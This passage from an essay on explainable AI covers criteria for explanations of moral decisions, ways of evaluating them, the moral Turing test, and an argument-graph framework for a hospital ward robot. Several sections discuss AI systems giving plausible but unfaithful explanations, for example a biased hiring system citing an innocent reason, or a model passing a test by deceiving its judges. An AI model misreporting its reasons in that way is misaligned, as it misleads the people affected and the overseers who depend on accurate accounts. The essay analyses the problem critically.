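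The replacement also removes a bad incentive. If developers scored explanations partly on permissibility, they could raise the score by making the system give more respectable reasons. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt recognized the danger of a cover-up, arguing that a biased system loses less trustworthiness by admitting the bias than by inventing an innocent reason.

### Other lists of criteria

Researchers have proposed many alternatives. In a 2025 talk, Speith reported finding nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations in 160 publications, with many synonyms and overlaps among the properties.

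Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, starts from research on how people explain things to one another. Their explanations are *contrastive*, meaning they answer "why this rather than that?" They are also *selective*, because people cite only one or two of many causes, and *social*, because the explainer adapts them to what the listener already believes. The contrast helps determine which facts are worth mentioning. On the hospital ward, "Why did the robot leave rather than stay?" calls for an answer about the battery, while the answer to "Why did it leave rather than call a nurse?" might be that nobody gave it an alarm.

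Miller also finds that the most likely explanation is often not the one people find most useful. Simplicity, generality and coherence matter at least as much to them. If an explanation is meant to generate trust, he suggests, these qualities could count "beside or even above likelihood". This advice is risky for moral decisions, because a simple and coherent story can raise trust whether or not the system deserves it, and users need calibrated trust. His findings about contrast and selection are safer to adopt, because designers can follow them without saying anything false.

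Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, condensed the literature on explaining machine learning into twelve properties:

| Group | Property | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness | Describes the model truthfully |
| Content | Completeness | Covers enough of the model's behaviour |
| Content | Consistency | Stays the same for identical inputs |
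| Content | Continuity | Changes little between similar inputs |
| Content | Contrastivity | Answers "why not?" or "what if?" |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Uses concepts that people understand, related in simple ways |
| Presentation | Compactness | Stays short |
| Presentation | Composition | Has a clear format and structure |
| Presentation | Confidence | Indicates how certain the model or the explanation is |
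| User | Context | Suits the user's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence | Fits what the user already knows and believes |
| User | Controllability | Lets the user interact with it |

Correctness is the same as fidelity, and several rows, including compactness and composition, cover comprehensibility. Assessability has no exact counterpart. Context is the closest, but an explanation can suit a loan officer's needs and expertise without helping her tell whether the loan decision was fair. This gap is understandable because Nauta and colleagues excluded ethical decision making and fairness from their review.

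Their list improves on Speith's by separating correctness from completeness. They compare correctness to "nothing but the truth" in a witness's oath, and completeness to "the whole truth". An explanation can be correct and still leave out something important.

Coherence, or agreement with what people already believe, is a doubtful virtue in an explanation of a moral decision. If a company believes its hiring system is fair but the system is biased, an accurate explanation ought to contradict that belief. Nauta and colleagues themselves warn against confusing coherence with correctness. An explanation may look unreasonable because of a fault in the model or in the method that produced the explanation, and people can't tell which by looking at it.

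Jacovi and Goldberg make the same distinction in different terms, between *plausible* explanations, which convince people, and *faithful* ones, which accurately reflect how the model reached its output. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. The judge would have been more careful with an explanation that looked absurd. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as an ethical issue in itself. Because a convincing explanation can be unfaithful, asking people whether they like an explanation is a poor test of its faithfulness.

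### What moral decisions add

A good explanation of a moral decision has to mention considerations that could make the decision right or wrong. Engineers could print every signal that passed through a hiring network when it ranked an applicant, April, last. The printout would be a true causal explanation, but as Baum, Köhl and Schmidt point out, it wouldn't help her decide whether the ranking was fair.

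When considerations conflict, the explanation also has to show how the system resolved them. Speith gives an example of how the ward robot might explain itself well when its battery was too low to complete a resuscitation. The robot recognised that the patient needed resuscitating. Its duty to attempt this whenever possible took priority over its duty to avoid running out of power. But given its battery reading, the attempt was overwhelmingly likely to fail, and it was certain that the robot could reach the charging station, so the robot concluded that it ought to recharge.

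This explanation lets a critic object on several grounds. The battery reading might be wrong, the robot might have underestimated how much a short attempt could achieve, or its designers might have forgotten a third duty, such as fetching help. The explanation doesn't say why the robot entered the room with so little charge, but Speith goes on to answer that. The robot had estimated that the patient most probably wanted water or medicine, and it could have delivered either and still got back to the charger.

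Being open to challenge matters more in explanations of moral decisions, because those decisions are harder to check in other ways. A later scan may show that a machine's diagnosis was wrong, but no later event will show whether a robot with enough charge for one resuscitation should have kept that charge for the patients who might need help that night. People will disagree about this. Whichever side they take, an explanation that names the principle behind the decision is useful to them, and one that merely declares the decision ethical is not.

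These demands specify what assessability involves when the quality being assessed is morality, so they don't require a fourth criterion. But they make explanations longer, which worsens a conflict between fidelity and comprehensibility.

### Translating a complicated explanation into a simple one

Speith's explanation of the ward robot is far simpler than the record it would have to be drawn from. He admits that only an expert might reach a similar explanation from that record, "if at all". Most systems have the same problem. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a paper on software for spotting fake reviews, warns against two extremes: faithful accounts that no one can use, and friendly stories only weakly connected to what the model did. Researchers disagree about how much approximation is acceptable. According to *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating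 Explanations* (2024), some consider unfaithful explanations misleading, while others think an approximation can give particular users enough understanding for a particular task.

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that even a very complex neural network already has an explanation, since one can derive its output from its inputs and the functions it computes. But nobody understands that explanation, so people need a way to simplify it by turning it into a second explanation that they find easier. Erasmus and colleagues call this step "interpretation", while Speith, who uses that word differently, calls it *mapping*.

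A mapping can change any part of an explanation. If it replaces the explanandum, the new explanation may be about something else, so Speith wants the explanandum to stay fixed. A mapping may also change only the presentation, for instance by turning a table of numbers into a coloured map. Speith thinks this loses no significant fidelity. The difficult cases are in between, where the explanandum stays the same but simpler considerations replace the real ones.

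One way to simplify an explanation is to restrict it to fewer cases. Erasmus and colleagues give the example of a network that learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both 1 and −1 produce 1. Someone who cares only about positive numbers can say that the network returns whatever it receives. This explanation is simpler and exactly right for positive numbers, but wrong for negative ones.

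Another way is to approximate the network's output *f*(*x*) for input *x* with a simpler function *g*(*x*), for example by making the total squared difference ∫(*f*(*x*) − *g*(*x*))² d*x* small. A decision tree can approximate a neural network as closely as we like. But trees that imitate useful networks tend to become very large, so the closer the match, the less the tree helps us understand the network.

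This formula is also a problem for moral explanations because it compares outputs, not reasons. A small decision tree might reproduce a year of the biased hiring system's rankings using only grades, if the applicants the system marked down for their race happened to have poor grades too. The tree's error would be close to zero, and it would give April an innocent reason. Similarly, an account of Kant's merchant as a man of principle fits every sale he has made.

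### Galileo's law and the missing error bound

Speith defends simplification with a comparison from physics. Under Galileo's law, an object falling from rest covers a distance *d* = ½*gt*² in time *t*, where *g* is constant. The law is strictly false, but it follows approximately from Newton's laws near the Earth's surface.

Newton's law of gravitation gives the force on a falling object as *F* = *γmM*/*r*², where *m* is the object's mass, *M* is the Earth's mass, *r* is the distance between their centres and *γ* is the gravitational constant. His second law of motion is *F* = *ma*. Setting the two forces equal and cancelling *m* gives an acceleration of *a* = *γM*/*r*². If *r* is the Earth's radius of 6,371 kilometres, *a* is about 9.81 metres per second squared, which is Galileo's *g*. The only mistake in this derivation is that it treats *r* as constant while the object falls.

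Speith argues that we can accept a little infidelity in a machine's explanation for the same reason that schools still teach Galileo's law. That law is a *limiting case* of Newton's laws, which are in turn a limiting case of relativity, but it is easy to understand and good enough for most everyday purposes.

The comparison supports part of his conclusion by showing that a false explanation can give real understanding and that insisting on perfect fidelity would be a mistake. Jacovi and Goldberg reach a similar view in machine learning. An explanation that approximates a model must lose some information, so they want researchers to ask whether it is faithful enough to be useful in practice.

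But Galileo's law has a known error bound. At height *h* above the ground, gravity is weaker than at the surface by a fraction of roughly 2*h*/*r*, where *r* is the Earth's radius. That is about 0.003 per cent for an object dropped from 100 metres and about 0.3 per cent from 10 kilometres. Anyone using the law can therefore work out how wrong it is, in which direction, and when to stop using it.

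A simplified moral reason usually has nothing of the kind. Suppose the ward robot could have resuscitated the patient but left to save its battery for other patients. A relative asks why and is told that the battery was too low. This is true in a sense, but she will naturally take it to mean that the robot couldn't have completed the resuscitation, which would excuse it completely. The answer omits the robot's choice to save its battery for others, and the whole moral question is whether that choice was right.

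Putting numbers on the reasons doesn't solve this. Suppose April's race accounted for 3 per cent of her score and her qualifications for the rest. Leaving race out of the explanation would remove the one fact that shows she suffered discrimination, even though dropping the smallest factor is normally a sensible way to simplify and would cause only a small error in the score.

Physics has safeguards against distortions of this kind. *SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) discusses the ideal gas law, which is based on the false assumption that gas particles don't interact. Physicists can add the interactions back in as a series of corrections and show that the corrections hardly matter at low pressure and high temperature. At high pressure they matter, so physicists switch to another law. The simplification therefore distorts only things that make no difference to what the law is meant to explain.

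Sullivan contrasts this with a model of nitrogen pollution that the Dutch health institute RIVM built in 2021. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads travelled only five kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. People were using the model to decide who was responsible for the pollution, and the assumption placed a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, so the institute later removed it.

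### What a simplified reason has to preserve

Speith partly answers this difficulty by arguing that an explanation may be less faithful in some respects if it is faithful in those that matter for the desideratum someone wants to assess. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt had already proposed a similar rule, that the simplified explanation must be permissible if and only if the actual one is. Under this rule, a system could tell April that she lacked experience when the real reason was her poor grades, but not when it was her race. They also require the simplified explanation to account for every output the actual one accounts for, given the same input.

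They sketch a three-part mechanism for this. An "Extractor" recovers the actual explanation, which people probably can't understand. A "Confabulator" uses the system's inputs and outputs to invent explanations that people can understand. A "Matchmaker" then picks an invented explanation that satisfies both conditions.

The rule is a sensible minimum, but following it requires knowing whether the actual reasons were permissible, which is what April wanted to learn from the explanation. If the Matchmaker could reliably determine this, it could tell her the answer. If it can't, she has no assurance that the match is a good one. Baum, Köhl and Schmidt acknowledge that they don't know how to ensure that the components themselves are trustworthy.

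The rule also fails to protect some information that people need. Experience and grades are both permissible reasons, but April would spend the next year differently depending on which one she heard. On the ward, people disagree about whether leaving was permissible, so a simplification that preserves the designers' verdict may hide what a visitor would object to.

*Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) proposes a more practical standard, under which an explanation can leave things out without becoming less faithful, as long as what remains is true and the factors it presents as decisive were decisive. A coarser restatement is acceptable if it keeps the structure that mattered to the decision and is labelled as an approximation. Experts and the organisation deploying the system determine which factors an explanation must always include.

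A list of factors that every explanation must include is probably the nearest substitute for an error bound. For the ward robot, the list might include any duty to a patient that the robot overrode, and whose interests it put first. The robot could then no longer say just that its battery was too low, but it could say that it had enough power to try to save this patient and kept it to help others later. That explanation is still one sentence, and the relative can understand it and object to it. The hospital has an interest in keeping the list short, so patients and regulators should help decide what goes on it.

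## How is the quality of an explanation measured, and is people's approval enough?

Suppose the hospital agrees on a list of factors that the ward robot's explanations must include, and the robot starts following it. To judge the explanations, the hospital could compare them with what the software did, quiz the nurses who read them, or check whether the nurses now stay close to the right patients. It could also just ask people whether they liked the explanations, which would be much cheaper.

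### Information, understanding and desiderata

Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, sort these options using a model that Langer and colleagues proposed in 2021. An evaluation can measure the information an explanation gives, the understanding people gain from it, or how well it achieves the goal it was meant to serve.

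Tests of the information examine the explanation itself, for instance its fidelity. A good result doesn't show that anyone learned anything from the explanation. For example, the robot's report about "critical status A-78ZB" was accurate but meant nothing to the patient.

Tests of understanding measure what the reader has learned. When the explanation is a simple model, such as a decision tree, researchers sometimes measure its size instead and assume that smaller means clearer. But they haven't agreed how small is small enough, and some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones. A more direct test is to quiz readers on which factors most affect the system's decisions. The examiner has to check the answers against how the system works rather than against the explanation, because otherwise a reader who learned something false from the explanation would get full marks.

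Tests of the desideratum measure whether people got what they wanted, such as faster work or a system they trust. They show little about why an explanation succeeded or failed. Speith and Langer warn that an explanation may raise trust by making the output look justified, without improving anyone's understanding. If trust doesn't rise, developers won't know whether the explanation was false, unclear or about the wrong thing.

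Speith and Langer also sorted published tests by whether they involve people. Tests without people need the fewest resources and mostly examine the information. Tests with people mostly examine understanding and desiderata, and every test of a desideratum that Speith and Langer found involved people. They recommend measuring all three, because a good result on one doesn't establish a good result on the others.

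### Changing the system to test fidelity

An explanation is a claim about which factors influenced a decision, so testers can change those factors and see whether the decision changes too. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) describe this approach in *Explainability in Focus*, their report on a seminar of twenty researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. A tester might mask the part of an image that, according to the explanation, mattered most to a classifier, or delete a rule from a rule-based system.

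Suppose the explanation is that the ward robot left to save its battery for other patients. A tester could replay the night in a simulator with the same battery reading but no other patients. If the simulated robot still leaves, the explanation is probably false.

Stumpf and colleagues also suggest checking whether an explanation is *comprehensive*, meaning it contains all the factors that were critical to the decision, and *sufficient*, meaning it gives the smallest set of factors that would lead to the same result. "The battery was too low" isn't comprehensive if the robot would have stayed in an otherwise empty ward with the same battery level.

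This kind of test can mislead when more than one factor would have been enough to produce the decision. Suppose April's race and her poor grades would each have been enough to put her last. If the tester changes only her race, she stays last, and race appears to have made no difference. The tester has to change both factors, separately and together, and a long application has a great many combinations to test.

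Testers also check *stability*, or whether similar cases get similar explanations. Stability is useful, but dishonest explanations can easily be stable too. For example, a biased system could give every rejected applicant the same innocent-sounding reason.

### Asking people to predict or decide

People are poor judges of their own understanding. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, cite a 2002 experiment in which people had to explain everyday objects with diagrams. The task showed that they had systematically overestimated how well they understood the objects. Speith and colleagues therefore propose treating understanding as a set of abilities that researchers can test: recognising what a piece of information means, assessing the system, predicting what it will do, intervening in it, explaining it and designing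 such a system.

The Dagstuhl researchers sketched an experiment to test whether explanations help people predict an AI system's decisions. An intensive care unit has one free bed, and a nurse must choose which of ten patients gets it. She chooses once on her own and again after seeing the system's ranking of the patients by urgency. Some nurses see only the ranking, while others also see one of two kinds of explanation. After several decisions, the nurses receive new cases and try to predict how the system will rank the patients. If the nurses who saw explanations predict better, they have probably learned something about the system from them.

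Prediction tests can mislead in two ways. In this design, the nurses in the explanation groups also see explanations of the new cases, and these may reveal the answer. For example, an explanation of what would have put patient B ahead of patient A shows that B was behind. People can also predict correctly from a false rule, as in the example of the program that might be sorting lists or reversing them.

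The nurses in the same experiment also have to choose a patient. The researchers would make the system right in 80% of cases and record whether each nurse follows its advice. Following bad advice counts as *overreliance*, and rejecting good advice counts as *underreliance*. Stumpf and colleagues distinguish reliance, which researchers can observe, from trust, which has no single measure. A nurse who has no time to do anything else may rely on a system she distrusts.

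Researchers can score the nurses only if they know which patient should have got the bed. Moral decisions often have no agreed answer. Nobody can mark a visitor right or wrong, for example, for thinking that the robot should have stayed. Researchers can still set tasks about facts that matter morally, such as whether a hiring system penalises applicants for their race. To test assessability directly, they could build one system that does this and one that doesn't, show people explanations from both, and see whether those people can tell the systems apart.

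The seminar's own plan for testing explanations of a hiring system doesn't go that far. Participants, some playing applicants, would look at different designs and fill in a questionnaire about how fair the system seems. The plan also checks fidelity and what participants have really understood. But unless the researchers know whether the system is fair, they can't tell whether a high fairness rating is a success or a failure.

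### What the Dagstuhl seminar left unsolved

Stumpf and colleagues name three open challenges. The first is deciding which aspects of an explanation to assess, since technical rigour and the needs of human readers are in tension. The second is finding consistent and reliable measures for those aspects. The third is fitting the aspects and measures to a particular use. An auditor, for example, needs explanations that are true and cover as many cases as possible, but has little use for a measure of how well people and the system perform together.

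Measures were inconsistent even within the seminar. Stumpf and colleagues define fidelity much as Speith does. But in one of the talks, Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI described explanations as arguments for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. He called such an explanation faithful if the model, when asked, confirms that it believes the facts and inferences. An explanation could be faithful in this sense even if changing every factor it mentions would not change the original decision.

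Other gaps are more about effort than concepts. In her talk, Stumpf said that many studies of explanation methods never involve people, and Nava Tintarev of Maastricht University said that few researchers repeat each other's experiments.

Fairness is especially hard to audit. As with hiring, the track record of loan decisions is incomplete, because nobody learns whether the people a bank refused would have repaid. Fairness can also depend on how the whole procedure works and on what the applicant learns about it, and ordinary explanations of a model cover neither. Stumpf and colleagues conclude that auditing needs kinds of explanation that the field does not yet provide.

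### The moral Turing test

Researchers can ask people to judge an explanation. In one widely used questionnaire, people rate from 1 to 5 how strongly they agree with statements such as "This explanation of how the software works is satisfying." A more ambitious idea is to compare the machine's moral reasoning with a human's.

Alan Turing proposed in 1950 that a machine should count as intelligent if people can't tell its answers from a human's. The philosopher Colin Allen and colleagues later adapted this to morality. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) describes their proposal, in which a system passes the *moral Turing test* if judges can't distinguish its moral discourse from a person's. A machine could fail by being noticeably better than people, so Allen and colleagues added a *comparative* version. Judges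 decide which set of responses is more moral, and the machine passes if it does at least as well as the human.

In *Against the moral Turing test*, Arnold and Scheutz (2016) argue that a moral Turing test is not enough to evaluate a system ethically. They object to using imitation as the standard because a system might pass by deceiving the judges, or by reasoning as poorly as people often do when it could have done better. They instead propose *verification*, in which designers build a system whose decision-making explicitly represents the norms it follows, so that others can check that its reasoning reliably leads to the right behaviour.

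Verification suits a system with hand-written principles, like Ethan, but is much harder to do with a language model. This may be part of the appeal of the moral Turing test, which can be applied to anything that produces text. But that difficulty doesn't make the judges' opinion better evidence.

Thomas and Hussain (2023), in *Moral Attribution in Moral Turing Test*, object that the test measures conversation, while morality is mainly about what an agent does. The philosopher Einar Duenger Bohn defended the test in an exchange with Diane Proudfoot that continued into 2025. The focus on words is less of a problem when the test is used to judge explanations, since an explanation usually consists of words. But the judges see only those words, so they have nothing to compare them with.

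Researchers still often use human opinion as the standard. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether the models match human judgements.

### When people preferred the machine's answers

Aharoni and colleagues ran both versions of the moral Turing test on GPT-4. They first asked 68 philosophy undergraduates to explain why ten actions were or weren't wrong. The actions ranged from robbing someone at gunpoint to wearing a T-shirt at a funeral. Trained raters picked the best human answer for each action. GPT-4 answered the same questions, and the researchers kept its first response each time. They limited it to 600 characters because its earlier answers had been much longer than the students'.

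The 286 American adults in the final sample saw the answers in pairs, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. For each pair, they chose which answer was better on each of ten qualities, or said that they had no preference. They preferred GPT-4's answers on seven of the ten, including virtue, fairness and trustworthiness. Out of ten pairs, the average participant chose GPT-4's answer as the more intelligent in about three more pairs than the student's, but as the more virtuous in only about one more. The answers did not differ significantly in compassion, emotion or bias.

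The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one answer in each pair and asked participants to identify it. Four in five participants were right more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one. Participants may have recognized its answers because they were better, though the differences they mentioned most often were word choice and length.

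A team led by Danica Dillion, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, found a similar preference in two studies. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 501 people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as more correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than those of ordinary Americans. Another 900 people then compared GPT-4o's advice on 50 dilemmas with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes *The Ethicist* column in *The New York Times*. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly higher on almost everything except nuance, where the difference was not significant. Dillion and colleagues concluded, as quoted in Scientific American, that language models have "in some respects achieved human-level expertise in moral reasoning".

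Some of this preference may be about style. A published reply to Aharoni and colleagues is titled *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* (2025). In another comparison with Appiah, which Knowledge at Wharton describes, the researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of his writing to imitate. Participants who saw both kinds of advice couldn't tell GPT-4's from Appiah's. The participants included 18 ethics experts, among them four pastors and a rabbi.

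In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 230 people human and machine answers to 60 scenarios, some of them dilemmas such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. The machine answers came from two old GPT-3.5 models. On dilemmas that involved harming someone in such a personal way, participants agreed more with the newer model than with people. When the researchers shortened the older model's answers and added typing errors, participants showed no preference between the machine and human answers on those dilemmas. But length and typing errors did not by themselves predict agreement, so style probably doesn't fully explain the results.

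Participants also agreed less with answers they believed a machine had written, whoever the real author was. Garcia and colleagues see this as a bias against AI, but participants could also have attributed answers to a machine because they disliked them. Either way, the ratings partly reflect something other than the content of the answers.

GPT-4's answers may well have been better moral arguments than the students', but the participants were rating justifications. On the robbery, GPT-4 wrote that the man had violated the passerby's right to safety and personal autonomy, which is a good reason to call the act wrong, whatever led GPT-4 to do so. When they gave their ratings, all but seven of the 286 participants assumed that humans had written the answers, so they can't have been judging whether the answers accurately described how a machine reached its judgments.

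### When the reasoning was flawed

People who can't see how a system decided might still notice errors in its stated reasoning. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Critical or Compliant?* using chains of thought, the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer. For 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, they had a model write sound reasoning about whether the conduct was acceptable. They left some chains intact and put one kind of error into each of the others. An *omission* removed an important premise or step, a *contradiction* made the chain conflict with itself, and a *hallucination* added a detail found in neither the picture nor the text. They also varied the tone, using words like "might" in hedged versions and "definitely" in confident ones.

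Each of 800 online workers read one chain of reasoning with its verdict. They said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements.

| Reasoning shown | Readers who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
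| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers' approval partly reflected the quality of the reasoning here, since agreement and trust both fell when it contained a contradiction or an invented detail. But about three readers in ten missed a contradiction, even though they had just been told in the question to look for errors. Six in ten noticed nothing wrong when the reasoning left something out. Some readers also reported errors in sound reasoning, so the real detection rate was probably even lower.

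Readers who missed an error rated the flawed reasoning 4.08 for agreement and 3.12 for trust, almost the same as others rated the sound reasoning. Those who spotted an error gave ratings of 3.30 and 1.99. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreeing with a verdict makes people less attentive, because people who already disagreed may have searched harder for a mistake.

Readers reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged chains and 40.5% of those with a confident tone, but their agreement and trust hardly changed. A hospital that surveyed only trust would therefore not notice that more confident wording had made its staff worse at finding mistakes.

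The result for omissions is the most worrying for explanations of moral decisions. Telling a relative that the robot's battery was too low, without mentioning that it was saving its charge for others, is an omission. Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in reasoning that six models had produced themselves. Some of the omissions in the experiment may have been harmless, because people leave out steps that seem too obvious to mention. But a reader who fills in the missing step can't know whether the system would have filled it in the same way.

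Other models are of limited help as checkers. The six models were also worse at detecting omissions than the other errors. Prompting specifically for missing premises raised the detection rate to 90%, but the checker then also flagged half of the sound chains.

### What approval can support

Approval is most useful for showing whether people can understand an explanation, and complaints are more useful than praise. If patients say they can't follow an explanation, it has failed them, whatever its other merits. Patients who say they understand it may be wrong, so asking them a few questions about what the system would do next is a useful check.

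Approval is only part of the evidence needed for assessability. People know what they wanted to find out, so they can report whether an explanation addressed it. April can say that "your score was the lowest" didn't help her judge whether the ranking was fair. But she can't tell from her own satisfaction whether she has judged it correctly. To test that, researchers have to compare people's judgements with the facts about the system, as in the experiment with a fair and a biased system.

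People's approval of an explanation is no evidence that it accurately describes how the system reached its decision, because readers have only the text. Even someone who caught every error in the experiment by Park and colleagues would have learned only that some of the arguments were bad. The system may still have relied on a bad argument, and an excellent one may have played no part in its decision. The relatives on the ward can tell the hospital whether they followed the robot's explanation and whether it answered their question. But the hospital has to examine the robot itself to find out whether it really left to save battery charge for other patients, for instance by replaying the night without those patients.

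## Can a system that decides by moral principles report its own reasons?

A hospital that wants to know why the ward robot left would find out sooner from a record of the considerations the robot weighed than by replaying the night in a simulator. Baum and colleagues designed their 2019 framework to produce such a record. The robot makes each moral decision by building arguments, and it stores them so that someone can later turn them into an explanation. Speith revised the framework in his dissertation.

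### What the robot knows and what it wants

The framework describes the world as a list of variables, such as the time, the robot's position, its battery charge and the task behind each waiting request. A complete set of values is a *world state*. The robot has exact values for some variables and probabilities for the rest. On the ward, only the task behind a request is uncertain. The robot's *options* are to answer the request or to recharge.

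Designers give every outcome a *utility*, a number that rewards the robot for answering requests and penalises it for running out of power. The *expected utility* of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a request arrives when the battery is low. With some invented numbers, the calculation for answering it looks like this:

| Possible task | Probability | Utility of answering | Product |
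|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch water | 0.70 | 2 | 1.40 |
| Bring medicine | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Resuscitation the battery can't complete | 0.05 | −20 | −1.00 |
| Expected utility | | | 1.65 |

The last task scores so badly because the robot would drain its battery without saving the patient, and could then help no one else. Recharging is worth 1. If only utility counted, the robot would answer the request.

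### Ranked principles

If the robot decided by utility alone, it could abandon a patient to save its battery charge for others. Baum and colleagues add moral principles to prevent this, and because they think the public wants firm guarantees about what a machine will never do. A principle takes a world state and returns the options it permits there. It *applies* if it rules out at least one option.

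This example needs only two principles, the first ranking above the second. The first requires the robot to resuscitate whenever it can complete the attempt, and in those cases permits only answering. The second requires the robot to avoid running out of power if it can, and so permits only recharging when answering would drain the battery.

A robot that had complete information about the state of the world could simply find the highest-ranked principles that apply, keep the options they all permit, and choose the one with the highest expected utility. Baum and colleagues call the first part of this procedure a *deontic filter* ("deontic" means concerning what ought to be done). Designers have to make sure that principles of equal rank never together rule out every option, or the robot will stop working.

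The exact wording of a principle matters. In the sample filter from 2019, a high-priority task permits only answering, even if the robot's battery is too low to finish the job. A robot following that filter on a low battery would start a resuscitation and run out of power partway through. But this mistake is easy to find, because anyone can read the filter.

### The argument graph

The principles depend on what the patient needs, which the robot doesn't know until it reaches the room. So it works through the possible cases in three steps and stores the result as a graph in which later arguments build on earlier ones.

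The first step is *case distinction*. For every possible case, and every principle that applies in it, the robot forms an argument about which options are permissible. If the patient wants water or medicine, neither principle applies, because the robot could deliver either and still get back to the charger. The robot therefore forms just one argument, which is that if the patient needs a resuscitation the battery can't complete, the duty not to run out of power permits only recharging.

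The second step is *aggregation*. The strength of an argument is the probability of its case multiplied by the weight of its principle, and the robot adds up the strengths that support each option. Speith suggests several ways of turning ranks into weights. One of his formulas gives the higher of two ranks a weight of 2/3 and the lower 1/3. Recharging therefore gets moral support of 0.05 × 1/3, or about 0.02, and answering gets none.

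In the third step, the *final choice*, the robot adds this support to the expected utility and picks the option with the highest total:

total(*φ*) = *EU*(*φ*) + Σ *P*(*ω*) × *w*(*ψ*)

Here *φ* is an option, *EU*(*φ*) is its expected utility, and *w*(*ψ*) is the weight of principle *ψ*. The sum covers every pair of a possible case *ω* and an applicable principle *ψ* that permits *φ*. Recharging scores 1.02 and answering scores 1.65, so the robot sets off to answer.

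The 2019 version limits the final choice to options that at least one applicable principle permits. In this example the only such option is recharging, so a 5 per cent chance of a hopeless resuscitation would stop the robot from fetching a glass of water. Speith's final argument solves this problem by comparing all the options. His pseudocode still loops over the shorter list, however, so two programmers could follow the same dissertation and build robots that behave differently.

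### At the door

When the robot enters the room, it detects that the patient needs resuscitating. It now has all the information its principles depend on, so it can use the simple filter. The duty to resuscitate doesn't apply, because the battery can't power a full attempt. The duty not to run out of power applies and permits only recharging, so the robot turns round.

An engineer could extract an explanation like this from the record:

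> Before departure, the system estimated a 0.70 probability that the call was for water, 0.25 for medicine, and 0.05 for a resuscitation beyond its battery capacity. It decided to answer because answering scored 1.65 and recharging scored 1.02. On arrival, it found that the task was resuscitation and that it had too little charge. Principle 1 (resuscitate if able to complete) did not apply. Principle 2 (avoid running out of power) applied and permitted only recharging, so the system decided to recharge.

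A relative needs something different:

> The robot expected your father to want water or medicine, and it had enough power to bring him either. When it arrived, he needed resuscitating. It would have tried, but its battery was too low to last, so it left to recharge.

If the relative asks why the robot didn't call a nurse, the answer isn't in the graph. Calling a nurse was not among the robot's options, so the graph contains no argument for or against it.

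An engineer can check these reasons by recomputing the decision with different facts. If the battery were fuller, for instance, the duty to resuscitate would apply and the robot would stay. Speith points out that nobody can recompute a human being's decision this way.

The record must also show which procedure the robot used. The filter removed the option of answering before the robot compared utilities, so the duty did decide the outcome. If the robot had instead built a new graph at the door, recharging would have won by about 1.33 to −20, but it would also have won by 1 to −20 without the duty. In that case, telling the relative that the robot left because of a duty would be misleading, since the utilities alone would have been enough to make it leave.

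### How much does a duty weigh?

The relative may also conclude that the robot puts saving lives first, which is true of its ranking of duties but not necessarily of the sum it calculates from them. The framework normally assumes that the robot knows its exact charge. Suppose instead that the gauge is unreliable, and there is a probability *p* that the battery would last through the resuscitation, though not for the journey back. The duty to resuscitate then supports staying with a strength of *p* × 2/3. The duty not to run out of power supports leaving with a strength of 1/3, because staying would drain the battery whether or not it lasted through the resuscitation. On moral support alone, the robot stays only if *p* is more than one half, so it would leave a patient whom it had a 40 per cent chance of saving.

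Utility can make this worse. Suppose leaving has an expected utility of 6, because the robot could help other patients later, and staying has 5. If the robot were certain that the battery would last, the filter would make it stay. If doubt about the gauge made it only 99 per cent certain, it would have to use the graph, where leaving would score 6.33 and staying 5.66, so it would leave, which the principles were supposed to prevent.

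Larger weights would fix this example, but nobody knows how large they should be, because moral support and utility have no common scale. Baum and colleagues add the two because physicists add forces, but physical forces come in the same units. The choice of addition also affects the outcome. In an example from both versions of the framework, one option has a moral force of 18 and a utility of 3, and another has 10 of each. Adding favours the first by 21 to 20, while multiplying favours the second by 100 to 54. Speith leaves the question open.

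He does offer designers some protection. They can choose weights so that no number of lower duties outweighs a higher one, which he thinks might suit a nuclear power plant. For the ward he prefers a mixture, in which many small errands can outweigh a moderately urgent one but nothing outweighs a resuscitation. This settles conflicts between duties, but the last step still adds utility. Designers could also give forbidden options a value of minus infinity, but the robot might then have no permitted option.

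There is a reasonable argument for adding the two, since a strict filter might reject a far more useful option whose moral support was negligibly lower. Baum and colleagues accept that adding them means they can't guarantee the robot will try to save a life whenever there is the slightest hope. They recommend a strict filter for systems such as autonomous weapons. For other systems, they are content that the robot's behaviour "always is justifiable", since it can always cite the option with the highest total. That total is a genuine reason explanation, but it justifies the behaviour only if the designers chose the right principles, weights and utilities.

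### A robot that learns from criticism

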